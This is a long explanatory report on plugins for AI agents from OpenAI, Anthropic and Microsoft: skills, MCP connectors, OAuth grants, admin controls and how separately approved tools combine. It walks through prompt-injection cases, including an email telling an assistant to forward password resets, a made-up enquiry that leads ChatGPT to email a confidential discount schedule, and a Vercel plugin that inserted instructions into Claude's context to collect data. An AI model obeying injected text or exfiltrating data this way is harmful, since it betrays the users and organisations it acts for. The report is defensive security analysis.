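# Vendor bundles of AI agent skills and connectors: inherited permissions and unplanned combinations

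## What a bundle contains and where an agent's permissions come from

An AI agent is a language model connected to other software so that it can look things up and take actions as well as write text. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft all sell such agents and also distribute bundles that add to what they can do. A bundle contains written instructions, connections to business services and sometimes programs, and a user or an administrator installs it as one unit. All three companies call these bundles plugins.

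Suppose an employee in a sales department installs a bundle for handling enquiries. Her agent can now read her mail, look up each sender in the customer database and draft a reply. Microsoft offers a similar product, a Dynamics 365 Sales plugin that lets its Copilot Cowork agent query leads, accounts and the sales pipeline. Installing the bundle usually gives the employee no new rights, since she could already open the mailbox and the database. But software can now use both on her behalf, in an order that the software determines.

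### The parts of a bundle

The written instructions come as skills, which are folders of directions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent loads to perform a kind of task. Agent Skills' *Specification* defines an open format for skills that agents from all three vendors can read. It requires only one file, SKILL.md, with a name, a description and instructions in ordinary prose. Anthropic developed the format and published it in December 2025, according to the software project Brainwires. Agents load a skill in stages. They start with the name and description of every installed skill, which take up about 100 tokens per skill (a token is a word or part of one). They read the full instructions when a task seems to fit, and open scripts or reference files only as needed. The description, which the skill's author writes, therefore strongly affects when an agent follows the rest of the skill. Microsoft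 advises authors to fill it with phrases that users are likely to type.

A connector lets an agent read from or act in another service; OpenAI calls it an app. Many connectors use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets agents find and call outside functions. A program that offers these functions is an MCP server, and each function is a tool. Anthropic contributed MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation (2025), which the Linux Foundation set up. In *Building Reusable Plugins with WIQD*, Levert (2026) builds a bundle for handling outages. Its server has four tools, which list incidents, fetch one incident, page the engineer on call and post to the public status page. The first two only read data, but the last two reach other people and cannot be fully undone.

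Microsoft's package is a .zip file containing a manifest (a list of contents), two icons and a folder of skills. It can include up to 20 skills and 10 connectors. For each connector, the manifest gives the address of an MCP server and the type of sign-in required. If the service requires credentials, the manifest contains only a reference number, and the credentials are kept in a separate Microsoft store. The manifest need not list the server's tools. According to Microsoft's *Manage plugins for Copilot Cowork*, the agent retrieves the current list from the server at run time. An administrator reviewing the package may therefore see an address and a description but not the operations available there, which can change after approval.

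The vendors' formats overlap a good deal. OpenAI's *Plugins in ChatGPT* lists skills and apps as a plugin's main contents, and says plugins can also include MCP programs that run on the user's own computer. Anthropic's *Install plugins* lists skills, connectors, subagents (specialised helpers the main agent can delegate to) and hooks (scripts that run at fixed points in a session). Microsoft supplies a script that turns a plugin for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, into a Microsoft package. The script copies the skills word for word and translates the connector entries, but it drops subagents, hooks and executable files. Microsoft's Copilot Cowork agent also ran on Anthropic's models at its general release in June, according to *Copilot Cowork is now generally available* (2026).

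A common format, Agent Plugins, followed that summer. GitHub's *Agent Plugins 1.0 in VS Code, Copilot CLI, and the Copilot app* (2026) dates the standard to 6 August and lists AWS, Anysphere, Microsoft, OpenAI and Vercel as its publishers, with Google joining as a maintainer the same day. Anthropic is not on that list, though the standard covers skills and MCP servers, and Anthropic created both. The standard has no fields for credentials. Kirschner (2026), one of its maintainers, writes in *From Skills and Tools to Portable Agent Plugins* that permissions, approval prompts and sandboxing (confining a program so that it cannot touch the rest of the machine) are left to each agent product. The same bundle can therefore run under tight controls in one product and loose ones in another, and a reviewer cannot tell from the package which controls will apply.

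### How a connector obtains access

Since the package carries no permissions, the agent has to get them elsewhere. OpenAI's *Authentication* describes the usual route, which follows OAuth, a long-established standard for letting one application act in another on a user's behalf. Applied to the sales bundle's mail connector, it runs as follows:

1. ChatGPT asks the connector's MCP server where its users sign in and which scopes it supports. A scope is a named permission that a service grants to an application, such as reading all of a user's mail.
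2. The first time a request calls for one of the connector's protected tools, a sign-in page opens. The employee signs in to her mail account and consents to the scopes on the screen.
3. ChatGPT receives an access token, a string of characters that stands for her consent, and keeps it for later use.
4. ChatGPT attaches the token to each later call. Before it runs the tool, the server is supposed to check who issued the token, which server it is for, whether it has expired and whether its scopes cover the operation.

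The employee signs in once. Microsoft's agent, for example, keeps the authorisation until she or an administrator revokes it. She gives her consent before nearly all of the agent's uses of it, and that consent covers kinds of operation ("read mail") without specifying their purposes.

Each token also belongs to one server. A token for the mail service gives no access to the customer database, and a well-built server rejects a token issued for another. But the agent can use both tokens. It can fetch a customer's contract terms with one, keep the text in its working memory, and write it into an email with the other. The database receives a valid read request and the mail service a valid write request, and neither token records where the text came from. OpenAI's *Security & Privacy* tells plugin developers to request the fewest scopes they can, check them on every call, and assume that malicious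 input will arrive. This limits what a single service can lose, but it doesn't let any service see what the agent is doing in the others.

### Whose rights the agent uses

In the sales example so far, the agent has delegated access, which means it acts with the permissions of the person using it. If the employee cannot open the finance department's folder, neither can her agent. Vendors normally set up many connectors this way. Microsoft does not let administrators sign in for their users, and OpenAI's *App Security Whitepaper* states that each user must link their own account even after an administrator has added a custom app.

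Other connectors run on a shared connection, which one person or an administrator sets up and an agent then uses on behalf of others. According to OpenAI's help page, some apps ask for the user's own account, while others need no sign-in or use a connection from the workspace administrator. Under a shared connection, the service treats every request as coming from the account that set it up, so its own access rules no longer separate the people who are asking. The agent product or the connector then has to separate them.

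A local program may need no token. When a bundle includes an MCP server that runs on the user's machine, the agent product starts it like any other program, and it runs with the user's own permissions unless something confines it. It can then usually access the user's documents, and often passwords or keys that other programs have left accessible. The Agent Plugins standard requires the files in a package to stay inside the package's own folder, but it explicitly states that this rule does not sandbox the running program. The user sees no list of scopes for such a program because no outside service is granting any.

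A skill has no permissions of its own. Its text tells the agent how to use the access it already has, including access through connectors outside the skill's bundle. For example, a sales skill that tells the agent to "check recent correspondence about this customer" may lead it to search the mail connector, a chat archive or a file store, depending on what else the employee has installed. Scripts inside a skill run with whatever rights the agent's working environment gives them.

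The same holds for restrictions in a skill. Levert's outage skill tells the agent to show the user who will be paged and wait for confirmation, and Levert counts it as an advantage of bundles that such guardrails travel with the tools. They do travel with them, and they probably prevent some mistakes. Still, they are sentences that a model reads. The paging tool works just as well when the agent calls it under another skill that has no such sentence. (The format has an optional field for listing pre-approved tools, but it is experimental.)

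### New grants and new uses of old grants

People who worry that a bundle "extends permissions" can mean two quite different things, and vendors' assurances tend to answer only one of them.

A new grant is a scope that nobody had given before, as when an employee connects a calendar for the first time or ChatGPT requests additional scopes for an existing connection. It usually involves a consent screen or a new entry in a list of connected applications, and an administrator can often refuse it. OpenAI's statement that installing a plugin "cannot bypass provider or workspace permissions" is about grants. So is Microsoft's assurance that "Tenant security boundaries do not change" (a tenant is one organisation's part of Microsoft's cloud), which comes from a notice to administrators that HandsOnTek's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Cowork* reproduces.

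Both statements can be true even when a bundle puts an old grant to a new use. For example, a salesperson may have the right to open all 30,000 records in the customer database, because nobody thought it worth the trouble to narrow her access, but open perhaps twenty a week. Her broad access did little harm while she needed a minute to read each record. An agent with the same right can go through thousands in an afternoon because a loosely worded request seemed to call for it. The organisation had been relying, without saying so, on a person's slowness and habits, and it no longer has that protection. A review can easily miss this change because the permissions are the same before and after the installation.

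### Outsider-written text and the confused deputy

The salesperson may not be the only one who directs the agent, because anyone who knows her email address can send it text to read. Prompt injection is text that an agent reads and treats as an instruction, although its user never gave it. Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term, writes in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) that language models are vulnerable because they receive the user's request and the contents of an email as one stream of tokens and cannot reliably rank instructions by where they came from. His example is an email that tells the assistant to forward its owner's password-reset messages to a stranger and then delete them.

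Security engineers knew of a closely related problem long before language models. In 1988 Norm Hardy described a compiler (a program that translates source code) on a commercial time-sharing computer. The compiler had permission to write to a system directory because it kept usage statistics there, and the company's billing file was in the same directory. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one user named the billing file. He didn't have permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, so the operating system let the compiler overwrite the billing data. Hardy used the term "confused deputy" for a program that has a permission and is used by someone who lacks it to do what he couldn't do himself.

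An agent that reads mail is in much the same position as Hardy's compiler, because it holds the employee's rights while reading text from strangers. Prompt injection is one way to confuse it, but over a shared connection, a colleague can also obtain a file he has no right to open just by asking for it, without any hidden text. The agent is also harder to fix. A programmer could repair the way Hardy's compiler handled a file name, but stopping an agent from acting on what it reads would remove what makes it useful.

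Willison's "lethal trifecta" is a rule of thumb for when injected text can lead to data theft. The agent needs access to private data, exposure to text written by outsiders, and a way to send data out. A mailbox contains both private data and text from outsiders. The sales bundle only drafts replies, so it seems to have no way to send data out as long as a person reads each draft before sending it. But Willison counts any tool that can make a web request, even to load an image, as a way to send data out. If the employee later installs a research bundle with such a tool, the agent meets all three conditions, even though neither vendor has shipped a faulty product. The rule covers only theft, and an outsider who wants the agent to delete records or change a payment doesn't need a way to send data out.

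How far vendors have closed the gap is disputed. In *30 posts tagged "lethal-trifecta"*, Willison welcomed OpenAI's Lockdown Mode of June 2026, which restricts outgoing network requests, but noted that its existence implies weaker protection in the default settings. In August he reported a test that Trajectory Labs ran for Anthropic, in which none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models in Claude Code's automatic approval mode. He asked for more independent confirmation and described another attack, through a malicious software package, that he doubted any version of automatic approval mode could stop. The result is impressive, but the test covered 72 scenarios in a programming agent, so it is weak evidence about an agent with access to both a mailbox and a customer database. Human approval is not an obvious substitute either. In another test that Anthropic published,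 1,053 paid participants each saw one clearly dangerous command among their permission prompts, and only 13.6% refused it.

### Fixed and open sequences

Companies linked mail to customer databases long before they used agents. In a conventional integration, a developer specifies the steps in advance. When a web form arrives, the program creates a record, then sends a standard reply to the address on the form. Like an agent, the program holds broad permissions and handles text written by outsiders. But it only copies that text as data from one field to another, and a reviewer can follow its single path from start to finish.

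An agent has no such path. It chooses each step after reading the result of the last one, so the text it finds affects what it does next. Suppose the sales bundle has four tools: search mail, read a message, look up a customer, and save a draft. There are 12 ordered pairs in which the output of one tool could feed another, few enough for the vendor to think through. A second bundle with six tools raises the number to 90. Of these, 48 join a tool from one bundle to a tool from the other, and neither vendor had much reason to test them. Most will be harmless or pointless, and some are what the employee wanted when she installed both bundles. The rest include unplanned combinations, which are sequences of separately permitted tool uses whose joint effect nobody reviewed or authorised. Security reviews of single products are likely to miss them.

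## ChatGPT plugins: installation and access as separate grants

Suppose the sales employee's company has a managed ChatGPT workspace, an account that administrators run for all its members. She wants help with her mail and finds Outlook Email in the plugin directory. OpenAI's *Outlook Email* listing describes the plugin as a way to search and reference mail. The plugin contains one app, and its listed capabilities are "Interactive" and "Write". The scopes that OpenAI requests for this app include sending mail, which a user could easily miss if she skims past the word "Write".

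Installing the plugin does not by itself give ChatGPT access to her mailbox. Access also depends on several other controls, which different people manage. The table shows how the controls in the early December 2026 version of OpenAI's *Admin controls, security, and compliance for plugins and apps* apply to her.

| Control | Who sets it | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Installation policy | Workspace administrator | Members installing the plugin |
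| Access to the Outlook app | Workspace administrator, by role on Enterprise and Edu plans | Any use of Outlook through ChatGPT by members who lack this access |
| Actions | Workspace administrator | Single operations, such as sending a message |
| Microsoft scopes | The company's Microsoft administrator, or the employee where company policy lets her | Kinds of operation that nobody has granted to OpenAI's application |
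| The employee's own rights | Whoever manages the mailbox or file | Access to anything she could not open herself |
| Approval setting | Workspace administrator | An available action running before she agrees to it |

If the installation policy is "Available", the user decides whether to install the plugin. If it is "Installed", the plugin appears in the user's account automatically. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes* (2026), administrators on those plans have been able to set this policy for each role since 8 October 2026. ChatGPT checks access to the app separately, so the user can have the plugin and still be unable to use Outlook through it.

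She then signs in to a Microsoft account, which need not be her work account. An administrator can limit the permitted email domains with the Manage domains setting, but an empty list permits every domain, so she could connect a private mailbox to the company's workspace. Preventing users from connecting a work mailbox to a private ChatGPT account requires a different restriction, which Enterprise customers have to request from OpenAI's support staff. It blocks new connections but leaves existing ones in place.

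Once she has connected, the approval setting determines when ChatGPT stops to ask her. "Always ask" covers reading as well as changes. "Allow read actions" lets ChatGPT read freely but requires her agreement before a change. Under "Allow low-risk actions", ChatGPT goes ahead with what it rates as low-risk and may ask about or refuse the rest. "Allow all actions" removes the prompts; OpenAI leaves it out of the standard workspace-wide menu but offers it for some individual apps. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT*, in its version of late August 2026, gives sending an email as an example of an action that may need extra review. The approval card describes the app and the proposed action, so she has to remember for herself what ChatGPT read beforehand. (These settings apply to ordinary conversations. Workspace agents have their own, which the agent's builder sets.)

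Some Enterprise administrators can also block ChatGPT from accessing certain content. For Outlook, they can exclude messages with chosen sensitivity labels, which are markings such as "Confidential" that an organisation attaches to messages and files. This also excludes the messages' attachments. But the exclusion depends only on the message's label, so ChatGPT can still access a spreadsheet labelled "Confidential" if it is attached to an unlabelled message.

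Some plugins in the directory have an OpenAI Verified badge. OpenAI awards it through a programme with selected developers, after reviewing a plugin for quality, reliability and usefulness. These criteria do not include security, and OpenAI says the badge does not replace an organisation's own privacy, security or vendor review.

### One Microsoft request for several apps

Granting the Microsoft scopes can take two administrators. One runs the ChatGPT workspace. The other runs Microsoft Entra, the service that manages a company's Microsoft sign-ins, and can consent on behalf of the whole organisation. OpenAI describes the procedure as follows:

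1. The workspace administrator opens a combined request for the workspace's Microsoft apps. It lists each Microsoft permission together with the ChatGPT actions that depend on it.
2. The workspace administrator can remove optional permissions. A permission that a selected action needs stays in the request until the administrator disables every action that needs it, including actions in the other Microsoft apps.
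3. The Entra administrator signs in to Microsoft and checks that the screen shows the right organisation and OpenAI's verified application.
4. The Entra administrator accepts the whole set or cancels. Microsoft's screen has no checkboxes for single permissions.
5. Back in ChatGPT, the workspace administrator enables the actions that the company wants, and each member connects an account.

The Outlook mail and calendar apps request overlapping permissions. As of early December 2026, OpenAI's *Outlook Email and Calendar apps in ChatGPT* lists 14 scopes for the mail app and 11 for the calendar app, with seven appearing in both lists. One of these is Contacts.ReadWrite, which covers creating, changing and deleting contacts. To remove it from a combined request, an administrator has to disable the relevant contact actions in both apps. According to OpenAI's *Microsoft Teams app and setup in ChatGPT*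 and *SharePoint app and setup in ChatGPT*, both from mid-November, the same procedure applies to the permissions for sending Teams messages and changing SharePoint files.

An Entra administrator who objects only to Mail.Send therefore has to cancel, ask the workspace administrator to disable the sending actions, and start again. Cancelling also delays everything else in the request, which puts some pressure on the administrator to accept. The result is much the same with Google. Its screen lets users select permissions, but ChatGPT requires all the ones it requests, and OpenAI's *Connecting and managing app accounts in ChatGPT* tells users to choose "Select all". A user who wants to grant less has to connect fewer Google apps.

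Acceptance creates a grant to OpenAI's application for the whole organisation, which may weaken a boundary that the earlier sales example relied on. In that example, the mail service and the customer database each had a token that didn't work for the other. But Outlook, SharePoint and Teams all offer their data through one Microsoft interface, Graph. Microsoft's *Understanding delegated access* explains that Entra records the scopes granted to an application, and that the tokens the application requests for a user then contain those scopes. If ChatGPT's Microsoft apps all act as one application, as OpenAI's description implies, a token that ChatGPT obtains for reading mail may also work for files. ChatGPT's own settings would then have to keep the apps' access separate.

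When the Entra administrator clicks "Accept", that consent determines which kinds of request Microsoft will honour from OpenAI's application, but ChatGPT can't do anything new yet. ChatGPT's own action settings control whether it makes those requests, so a workspace administrator has to enable sending separately. Delegated access also requires the employee to sign in, because until then ChatGPT has no token to act for her and can't open her mailbox. If the company approves further permissions later, she may have to reconnect before ChatGPT can use them.

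When ChatGPT calls Microsoft, Microsoft checks the employee's own rights as well as the application's scopes. The scope names can mislead an administrator about this, because Microsoft uses the name Files.Read.All for two different permissions. The delegated version covers the files that the signed-in user can open, while the application version works without any user and covers every file in the organisation. OpenAI's SharePoint app uses the delegated version, so an administrator who reads "All" literally will overestimate what one employee's agent can reach. But once every member has connected, the agents together can reach every file that any member can open, which in many companies is most of the files.

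Microsoft calls consent for a whole organisation "a sensitive operation". Once an administrator gives it, users no longer see a consent prompt for the application unless it requests a permission the administrator hasn't granted. Employees still sign in, but they may never see the list of scopes that shows what the agent can do. An administrator can still limit the application to assigned users.

Companies also can't narrow the grant as far as Microsoft's own system allows. Microsoft's Sites.Selected scope confines an application to chosen SharePoint sites, but ChatGPT's live SharePoint search doesn't support it. Administrators instead use a list inside ChatGPT to keep it out of a site. This may work well, but the company relies on OpenAI to enforce a limit that Microsoft could otherwise have enforced independently.

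### Defaults and later changes

How much of this an administrator reviews depends partly on OpenAI's default settings. On ChatGPT Business, apps are on by default, and an administrator can turn an app off only for the whole workspace. New Enterprise and Edu workspaces start with a selected set of apps, and new plugins and apps are generally off by default. The Google Drive app's newer actions for documents, spreadsheets and slides are likewise on by default for Business, but off for Enterprise and Edu until an administrator enables them. A company on the Business plan that never opens the settings page therefore gets the wider access, and it may well have nobody responsible for reviewing those settings.

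OpenAI also adds actions to apps that a company has already approved. Where an app supports the control, an administrator can choose among three settings:

- Enable all new actions.
- Only enable new read actions.
- Disable new actions, which leaves actions that were already on as they were.

Allowing only new read actions stops an agent from gaining new ways to change records, but an agent can meet two of the three conditions in Willison's lethal trifecta by reading private data and text written by outsiders. If the agent can already send mail, which meets the third condition, a new read action in another app may complete the trifecta.

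OpenAI marks some of the actions in the Microsoft request "Upcoming", meaning administrators can review the permission before the action is available. If a company accepts such a permission and has also chosen to enable all new actions, then going by OpenAI's description, the action could start working on the day OpenAI releases it, with no further decision by either administrator.

When a workspace administrator disables an action, Microsoft's grant stays in place, and the administrator can enable the action again without going back to Entra. The "Approved" label in ChatGPT can also be out of date. It means that a permission was part of the last approval completed through ChatGPT, but an Entra administrator may have revoked the grant since.

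A company can import a marketplace, a catalogue of plugins kept in a GitHub repository. According to OpenAI's *Importing and syncing plugin marketplaces from GitHub* (late October 2026 version), ChatGPT checks a newly imported marketplace for changes every day. The first import adds every valid plugin without a separate approval for each, and later syncs can add more. These plugins start as "Available", so members can find and install them, even though new plugins on the Enterprise plan generally start switched off.

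Synchronisation replaces the contents of plugins that people already have and keeps the installation policy that the administrator chose for the earlier version, but it does not connect anyone's account or grant access to any app. If the policy is "Installed", anyone who can change the repository can change the instructions that every member's agent may follow, usually within a day. OpenAI advises companies to review changes in the repository before merging them. A company can also tie the import to one fixed version. Deleting a bad plugin from the repository does not remove it from ChatGPT, which keeps the imported copy and only marks it "No longer in source".

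Custom apps connect ChatGPT to an MCP server of the company's choosing. Administrators can refresh a published app's list of tools from the settings page. If the list stays fixed until they do, custom apps are safer in this respect than Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, which fetches the current list at run time. But OpenAI doesn't verify custom apps, and it tells companies to add only those they know and trust.

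### What installing a plugin can still change

OpenAI's claim that installation "cannot bypass provider or workspace permissions" fits this design. As the vendors describe it, a plugin package can't create a grant. For example, the Outlook Email plugin can't turn on the Outlook app for a role that lacks it, add Mail.Send to the permissions the company granted, or open a colleague's private mailbox. The evidence is the vendors' own documentation, not independent testing, and a software fault could still break the separation between installation and access.

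A plugin can still use an existing grant for a new purpose. Suppose the workspace administrator enabled sending in the Outlook app so the sales team could confirm meetings by email. Later, the employee installs another plugin that follows up on sales calls and also requires Outlook. OpenAI says that a plugin inherits the role and action settings of the apps it requires, so the new plugin can send mail from the day it is installed. The administrator permitted sending with meeting confirmations in mind, but the follow-up plugin may send different material to different people.

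Plugins that contain only skills are subject to even fewer controls because they have no app to enable and no scopes to request, yet their instructions can use any app the employee has already connected. Administrators also have less control over who uses these plugins. They can choose which roles get one automatically, but once they enable it for the workspace, other eligible members can use it too, even if their role shows "Disabled". A company that wrote a skill for its contract lawyers could not rely on the role setting to keep the sales department from using it.

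OpenAI says that ChatGPT automatically uses installed plugins when they are relevant to a request, so the employee does not have to choose one each time. Some plugins also support events, so a change to a document or a reply in a thread, including a reply from someone else, can start a task that the user defined earlier.

This is a change from custom GPTs, which OpenAI is replacing with plugins. A custom GPT is a version of ChatGPT set up for one purpose, with its own instructions, reference files and sometimes connections to other services. A user chooses it by opening it or mentioning it by name in a conversation. According to the late-October version of OpenAI's *GPTs in ChatGPT*, affected Enterprise workspaces lost the ability to create new GPTs on 26 October 2026. OpenAI set the standard retirement date for 11 December, with 11 February 2027 for workspaces that have an approved deferral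 or are under FedRAMP, the US government's security programme for cloud services. Companies can often migrate a GPT's instructions and files into a plugin, but ChatGPT may then apply those instructions without the user choosing them, alongside whatever else the user has installed.

OpenAI's Sales plugin alone lists 41 apps and 18 skills. destinationCRM's *OpenAI Releases Plugin in Codex for Sales Professionals* (2026), which reported its launch on 2 June, mentions preparing for meetings, completing follow-ups and updating customer records among its uses. A sales team will connect only a few of the apps, but those will likely include a mailbox, a customer database and a file store.

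A hypothetical case shows how separate approvals can combine. An employee has connected Outlook and SharePoint to ChatGPT, and one of her plugins has a skill that tells ChatGPT to answer enquiries using relevant internal material. A stranger posing as a prospective customer emails her to ask what discounts similar companies receive. When she asks ChatGPT to deal with the morning's enquiries, it reads the email, searches SharePoint, finds the discount schedule and writes the figures into a reply.

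None of the access controls would stop this. The administrator has made the plugin available, enabled both apps for the employee's role, and allowed reading in SharePoint and sending in Outlook. Microsoft has a grant on record for each operation. The employee is entitled to open the discount schedule and to write to a customer.

If the approval setting is "Allow read actions", ChatGPT searches her files without asking, then shows her a card before it sends the reply. This is the first chance anyone has to notice that confidential figures are about to leave the company, and she may miss them if it is her tenth card of the morning. If the administrator has chosen "Allow all actions" for Outlook, there may be no card, though OpenAI's general safety protections might still block the message.

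A sensitivity label on the discount schedule could have stopped the sequence earlier. Administrators can exclude labelled SharePoint files, and ChatGPT would then not have found the schedule. The employee would also have been unable to use ChatGPT to check a discount for herself.

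## Claude plugins: connectors, local programs and hooks in one package

As with ChatGPT's plugins, installing a Claude plugin does not by itself give it access to a mailbox or a database. Both vendors' plugins can also contain programs that run on the employee's own computer, and installing the package may be the only permission anyone gives those programs.

Claude Cowork, an agent for office work unrelated to Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, has had plugins since 30 January 2026, when Anthropic published *Customize Cowork with plugins*. The rules have changed often since. In early July, according to Anthropic, chat didn't use plugins, and a user who installed one with a connector could get a prompt to sign in. By 2 December, Anthropic had made plugins' skills and connectors available in chat, and installing a plugin no longer added a connector or signed the user in to one.

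### What two plugins contain

Suppose the sales employee's company has an Enterprise plan and she adds Anthropic's Sales plugin. Anthropic lists skills for researching accounts, preparing for calls, writing daily briefings, drafting outreach and comparing competitors. Pace's *Sales*, a page that republishes the plugin unedited, lists connectors for 19 services in ten categories. The services include Gmail, Slack, the customer database HubSpot and the meeting transcriber Fireflies.

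The same list gives each category a general placeholder, such as "email", and suggests products the plugin doesn't include, such as Salesforce. The skills therefore seem to refer to kinds of service rather than particular products, so they may also use a database connector the company already had.

Installing the plugin does not connect any of these services. In the process Anthropic described in mid-November, an Owner (its term for a senior administrator) first adds the connector for the organisation, and the employee then connects it with her own account. Enterprise companies can also connect members automatically through the company's sign-in service, according to the 7 November version of Anthropic's *Set up role-based permissions on Enterprise plans*. This saves time, but the employee may never see a sign-in page that would have told her Claude was gaining access to a service.

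A plugin from Vercel, a web hosting company, is a better example of subagents and hooks. Vercel launched it with three specialist subagents, five commands and seven hooks alongside its skills. The table shows where each kind of part gets its access and which Anthropic products can run it, based mainly on the 26 November version of Anthropic's *Use plugins in Claude*.

| Part | Access it uses | Where it works |
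|---|---|---|
| Skill | None of its own; it directs the tools Claude already has | Chat, Cowork, Claude Code |
| Remote connector | The account that the employee connects | Chat, Cowork, Claude Code |
| Local MCP server | The employee's own access on her computer | Cowork sessions on her computer, Claude Code |
| Subagent | Tools available in the session, within any limits its author sets | Cowork, Claude Code |
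| Hook | The employee's own access, when it runs a command on her computer | Cowork, Claude Code |

Anthropic restricts subagents more than the other parts of a plugin. According to Anthropic's *Plugins reference*, a plugin's subagent can't define hooks, add MCP servers or choose its own permission mode, "for security reasons". But the plugin itself can still contain hooks and MCP servers, so a reviewer has to read the whole package.

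### Programs on the employee's computer

Anthropic warns that a plugin's local MCP servers "run on your computer with the same permissions as any other program you run". A server's tools show what Claude can use it for, but not everything the program can do. A server whose only tool converts documents could also read the employee's other files or upload them.

Cowork isolates the code that Claude writes by running it on Anthropic's servers, as Anthropic's *Get started with Claude Cowork* explains, or in a virtual machine (a simulated computer) when the session is local. Judging by Anthropic's warning, a local MCP server runs outside this isolation. One plugin can therefore combine an isolated script with a server that has no such confinement.

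The plugin's page marks such a server "Runs in each session", which a user could easily take for a note about timing. Enterprise administrators can disable local servers altogether. (In a case discussed later, a calendar entry led to commands on a computer through programs of this kind.)

Hooks run in response to events, such as the start of a session, whereas Claude chooses when to use a tool. An instruction in a skill telling Claude to ask first therefore has no effect on a hook. According to Anthropic, hooks in Claude Code can be shell commands, web requests, tool calls, model prompts or subagents.

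The Vercel plugin shows how much a hook can observe. According to TechRadar's *'That felt wrong'*, a developer working on a project unrelated to Vercel saw a request to share the text of prompts. The plugin was also capturing complete shell commands, including sensitive details of the working environment. On Hacker News in April 2026, andrewqu, replying for Vercel, confirmed that the plugin collected tool calls and shell commands. andrewqu added that the data was anonymous, one setting turned off all collection, and Vercel collected prompt text only from users who agreed.

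To request that agreement, the plugin inserted instructions into the text Claude reads. In the same reply, andrewqu called this a "prompt injection approach" and attributed it to the limits of Claude Code's plugin system. The plugin's hooks ran in every session, so it could record work unrelated to Vercel even though no attacker was involved and no service had granted a new scope.

Vercel has since narrowed the plugin's default behaviour. It later described two default hooks, one at the start of a session and one at the end. According to its current documentation, the plugin activates automatically at the start of a session only in empty folders and in projects it recognises as using Vercel, Next.js or eve. A company that approved the plugin by name would have approved all of these versions.

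File types don't reliably show whether a plugin runs code. Claude for Government, Anthropic's edition for public agencies, accepts only text files in a plugin, apart from an icon, and rejects skills that contain scripts. But a hook's definition is itself text, so a package can pass these checks and still run a command on a member's machine. As of 21 November, Anthropic marks such packages "Runs code" at upload and asks the administrator to confirm that they are trustworthy. One confirmation covers every marked plugin in a marketplace file, and Anthropic holds the administrator responsible for reading the full contents of every plugin, marked or not.

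### Who gets a plugin

On 24 February 2026, less than a month after the first Cowork plugins, Anthropic gave companies a way to distribute their own plugins. *Cowork and plugins for teams across the enterprise* announced private marketplaces, automatic installation and provisioning for individual users. Companies could use private GitHub repositories as plugin sources, though only in a private beta at first.

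By 23 November, an administrator could choose among four settings for each plugin, according to Anthropic's *Manage plugins for your organization*:

- "Not available" hides the plugin from members.
- "Available to install" lets members add it themselves.
- "Installed by default" adds it for everyone, but members can turn it off.
- "Required" adds it for everyone, and members can't turn it off or remove it.

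The last two settings also install the plugin in Claude Code for members who sign in there with the same account. Hooks do nothing in chat, but in Claude Code a plugin's hooks, subagents and MCP servers run on the member's computer. An administrator who tests a plugin in chat and then makes it required may therefore install programs that never ran during the test. Anthropic advises administrators to review the hooks first.

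Enterprise administrators can choose a different setting for a group. If someone belongs to several groups, the most permissive setting applies, and Anthropic counts "Required" as the most permissive. If a company hides a plugin from the finance group but requires it for managers, a finance manager gets the plugin and can't remove it. Anthropic says it doesn't intend these groups as "a security boundary". To keep a plugin from most people, an administrator has to make it unavailable to the whole organisation and add exceptions for chosen groups.

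As of 27 November, a single setting turns both Cowork and its plugins on or off, and it is on by default for most organisations. A company that wants Cowork without plugins has to hide the ones it distributes and restrict the sources from which members can add others. Turning Cowork off doesn't stop plugins from syncing to Claude Code, where they can do the most on a member's computer. To stop that sync, an administrator can turn off skills for the organisation or change a setting in Claude Code.

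An Owner can restrict plugin sources with lists of permitted and forbidden marketplaces. The lists don't affect marketplaces that members added earlier, or plugins that they upload as files. Anthropic scans every version of the plugins in its own directory, and a person reviews each new listing. Neither check covers uploaded plugins or plugins from a marketplace that the user added by its address.

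Plugins can also change after someone has looked at them. Users receive marketplace updates without being asked to accept them, and a plugin shared by a colleague changes whenever the colleague updates it. A company that requires review for its own plugin library is better protected, because users stay on the approved version until a reviewer accepts the next one.

### Roles and connector tools

Roles determine which connectors an installed plugin can use. Anthropic announced roles for Enterprise plans in spring 2026 in *Making Claude Cowork ready for enterprise*, together with organisation-wide limits on individual connector tools. The 25 November version of Anthropic's *Manage custom roles on Enterprise plans* lists three permission levels for each tool: "Always allow", "Needs approval" and "Blocked". An administrator sets one level for the whole organisation and another for each role.

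Claude takes the most permissive access level among a member's roles, compares it with the organisation-wide policy, and applies the stricter of the two. A role can therefore narrow the access the policy allows but can't widen it.

Suppose the organisation-wide policy for the tool that sends Gmail messages is "Needs approval". An employee's sales role blocks the tool, but she also has an all-staff role that sets it to "Always allow". The all-staff role overrides the block, and the organisation-wide policy then limits her to "Needs approval". She can therefore send mail through Claude, with approval, even though an administrator blocked the tool for the sales team. To stop her, the administrator has to block it in both roles or for the whole organisation.

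When a block applies, Claude can't see the blocked tool, so it can't use it in an unplanned combination. Anthropic's example is a role that can search Jira, a system for tracking work, but can't use any of its other tools. These limits apply only to members with the "Custom" role type, and only to connectors that the organisation has added. They don't cover a server that a member runs on her own machine.

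When Anthropic turned on connector permissions for a company, existing roles began with every connector at "Always allow", so that nobody lost access. As of 7 November, new roles begin at "Needs approval". A company with older roles may therefore have "Always allow" without having chosen it.

### Approving tools that can write

As of 27 November, Cowork also by default doesn't let members permanently approve connector tools that can write, meaning send, create, change or delete something. Until an Owner turns on the setting that allows this, members have to approve these tools in each task, even if they saved a permanent approval earlier. No role can override this requirement.

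Tools that only read are exempt if the connector labels them as read-only. Anthropic says that most custom connectors don't label their tools, so Cowork applies the rule to all of those unlabeled tools, including harmless searches. This adds prompts, but it is safer than wrongly exempting a tool. Cowork relies on the connector's label, so a tool that its developer wrongly labels as read-only could change records without this approval.

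A correctly labeled tool can still be harmful. For example, looking up a company in ZoomInfo, one of the Sales plugin's data services, may change nothing there, but it sends the search terms to ZoomInfo.

Whether Claude asks at all also depends on the mode that the employee chooses. "Manually approve" (Manual) makes Claude stop for approval. "Automatically approve" (Auto) replaces most prompts with an automated check for risks such as data theft and prompt injection. "Skip all approvals" (Skip) removes the automated check as well. Anthropic described their effects as follows on 24 November:

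| Setting for the tool | Manual | Auto | Skip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always allow | Runs | Runs without the automated check, unless the connector marks the tool as destructive | Runs |
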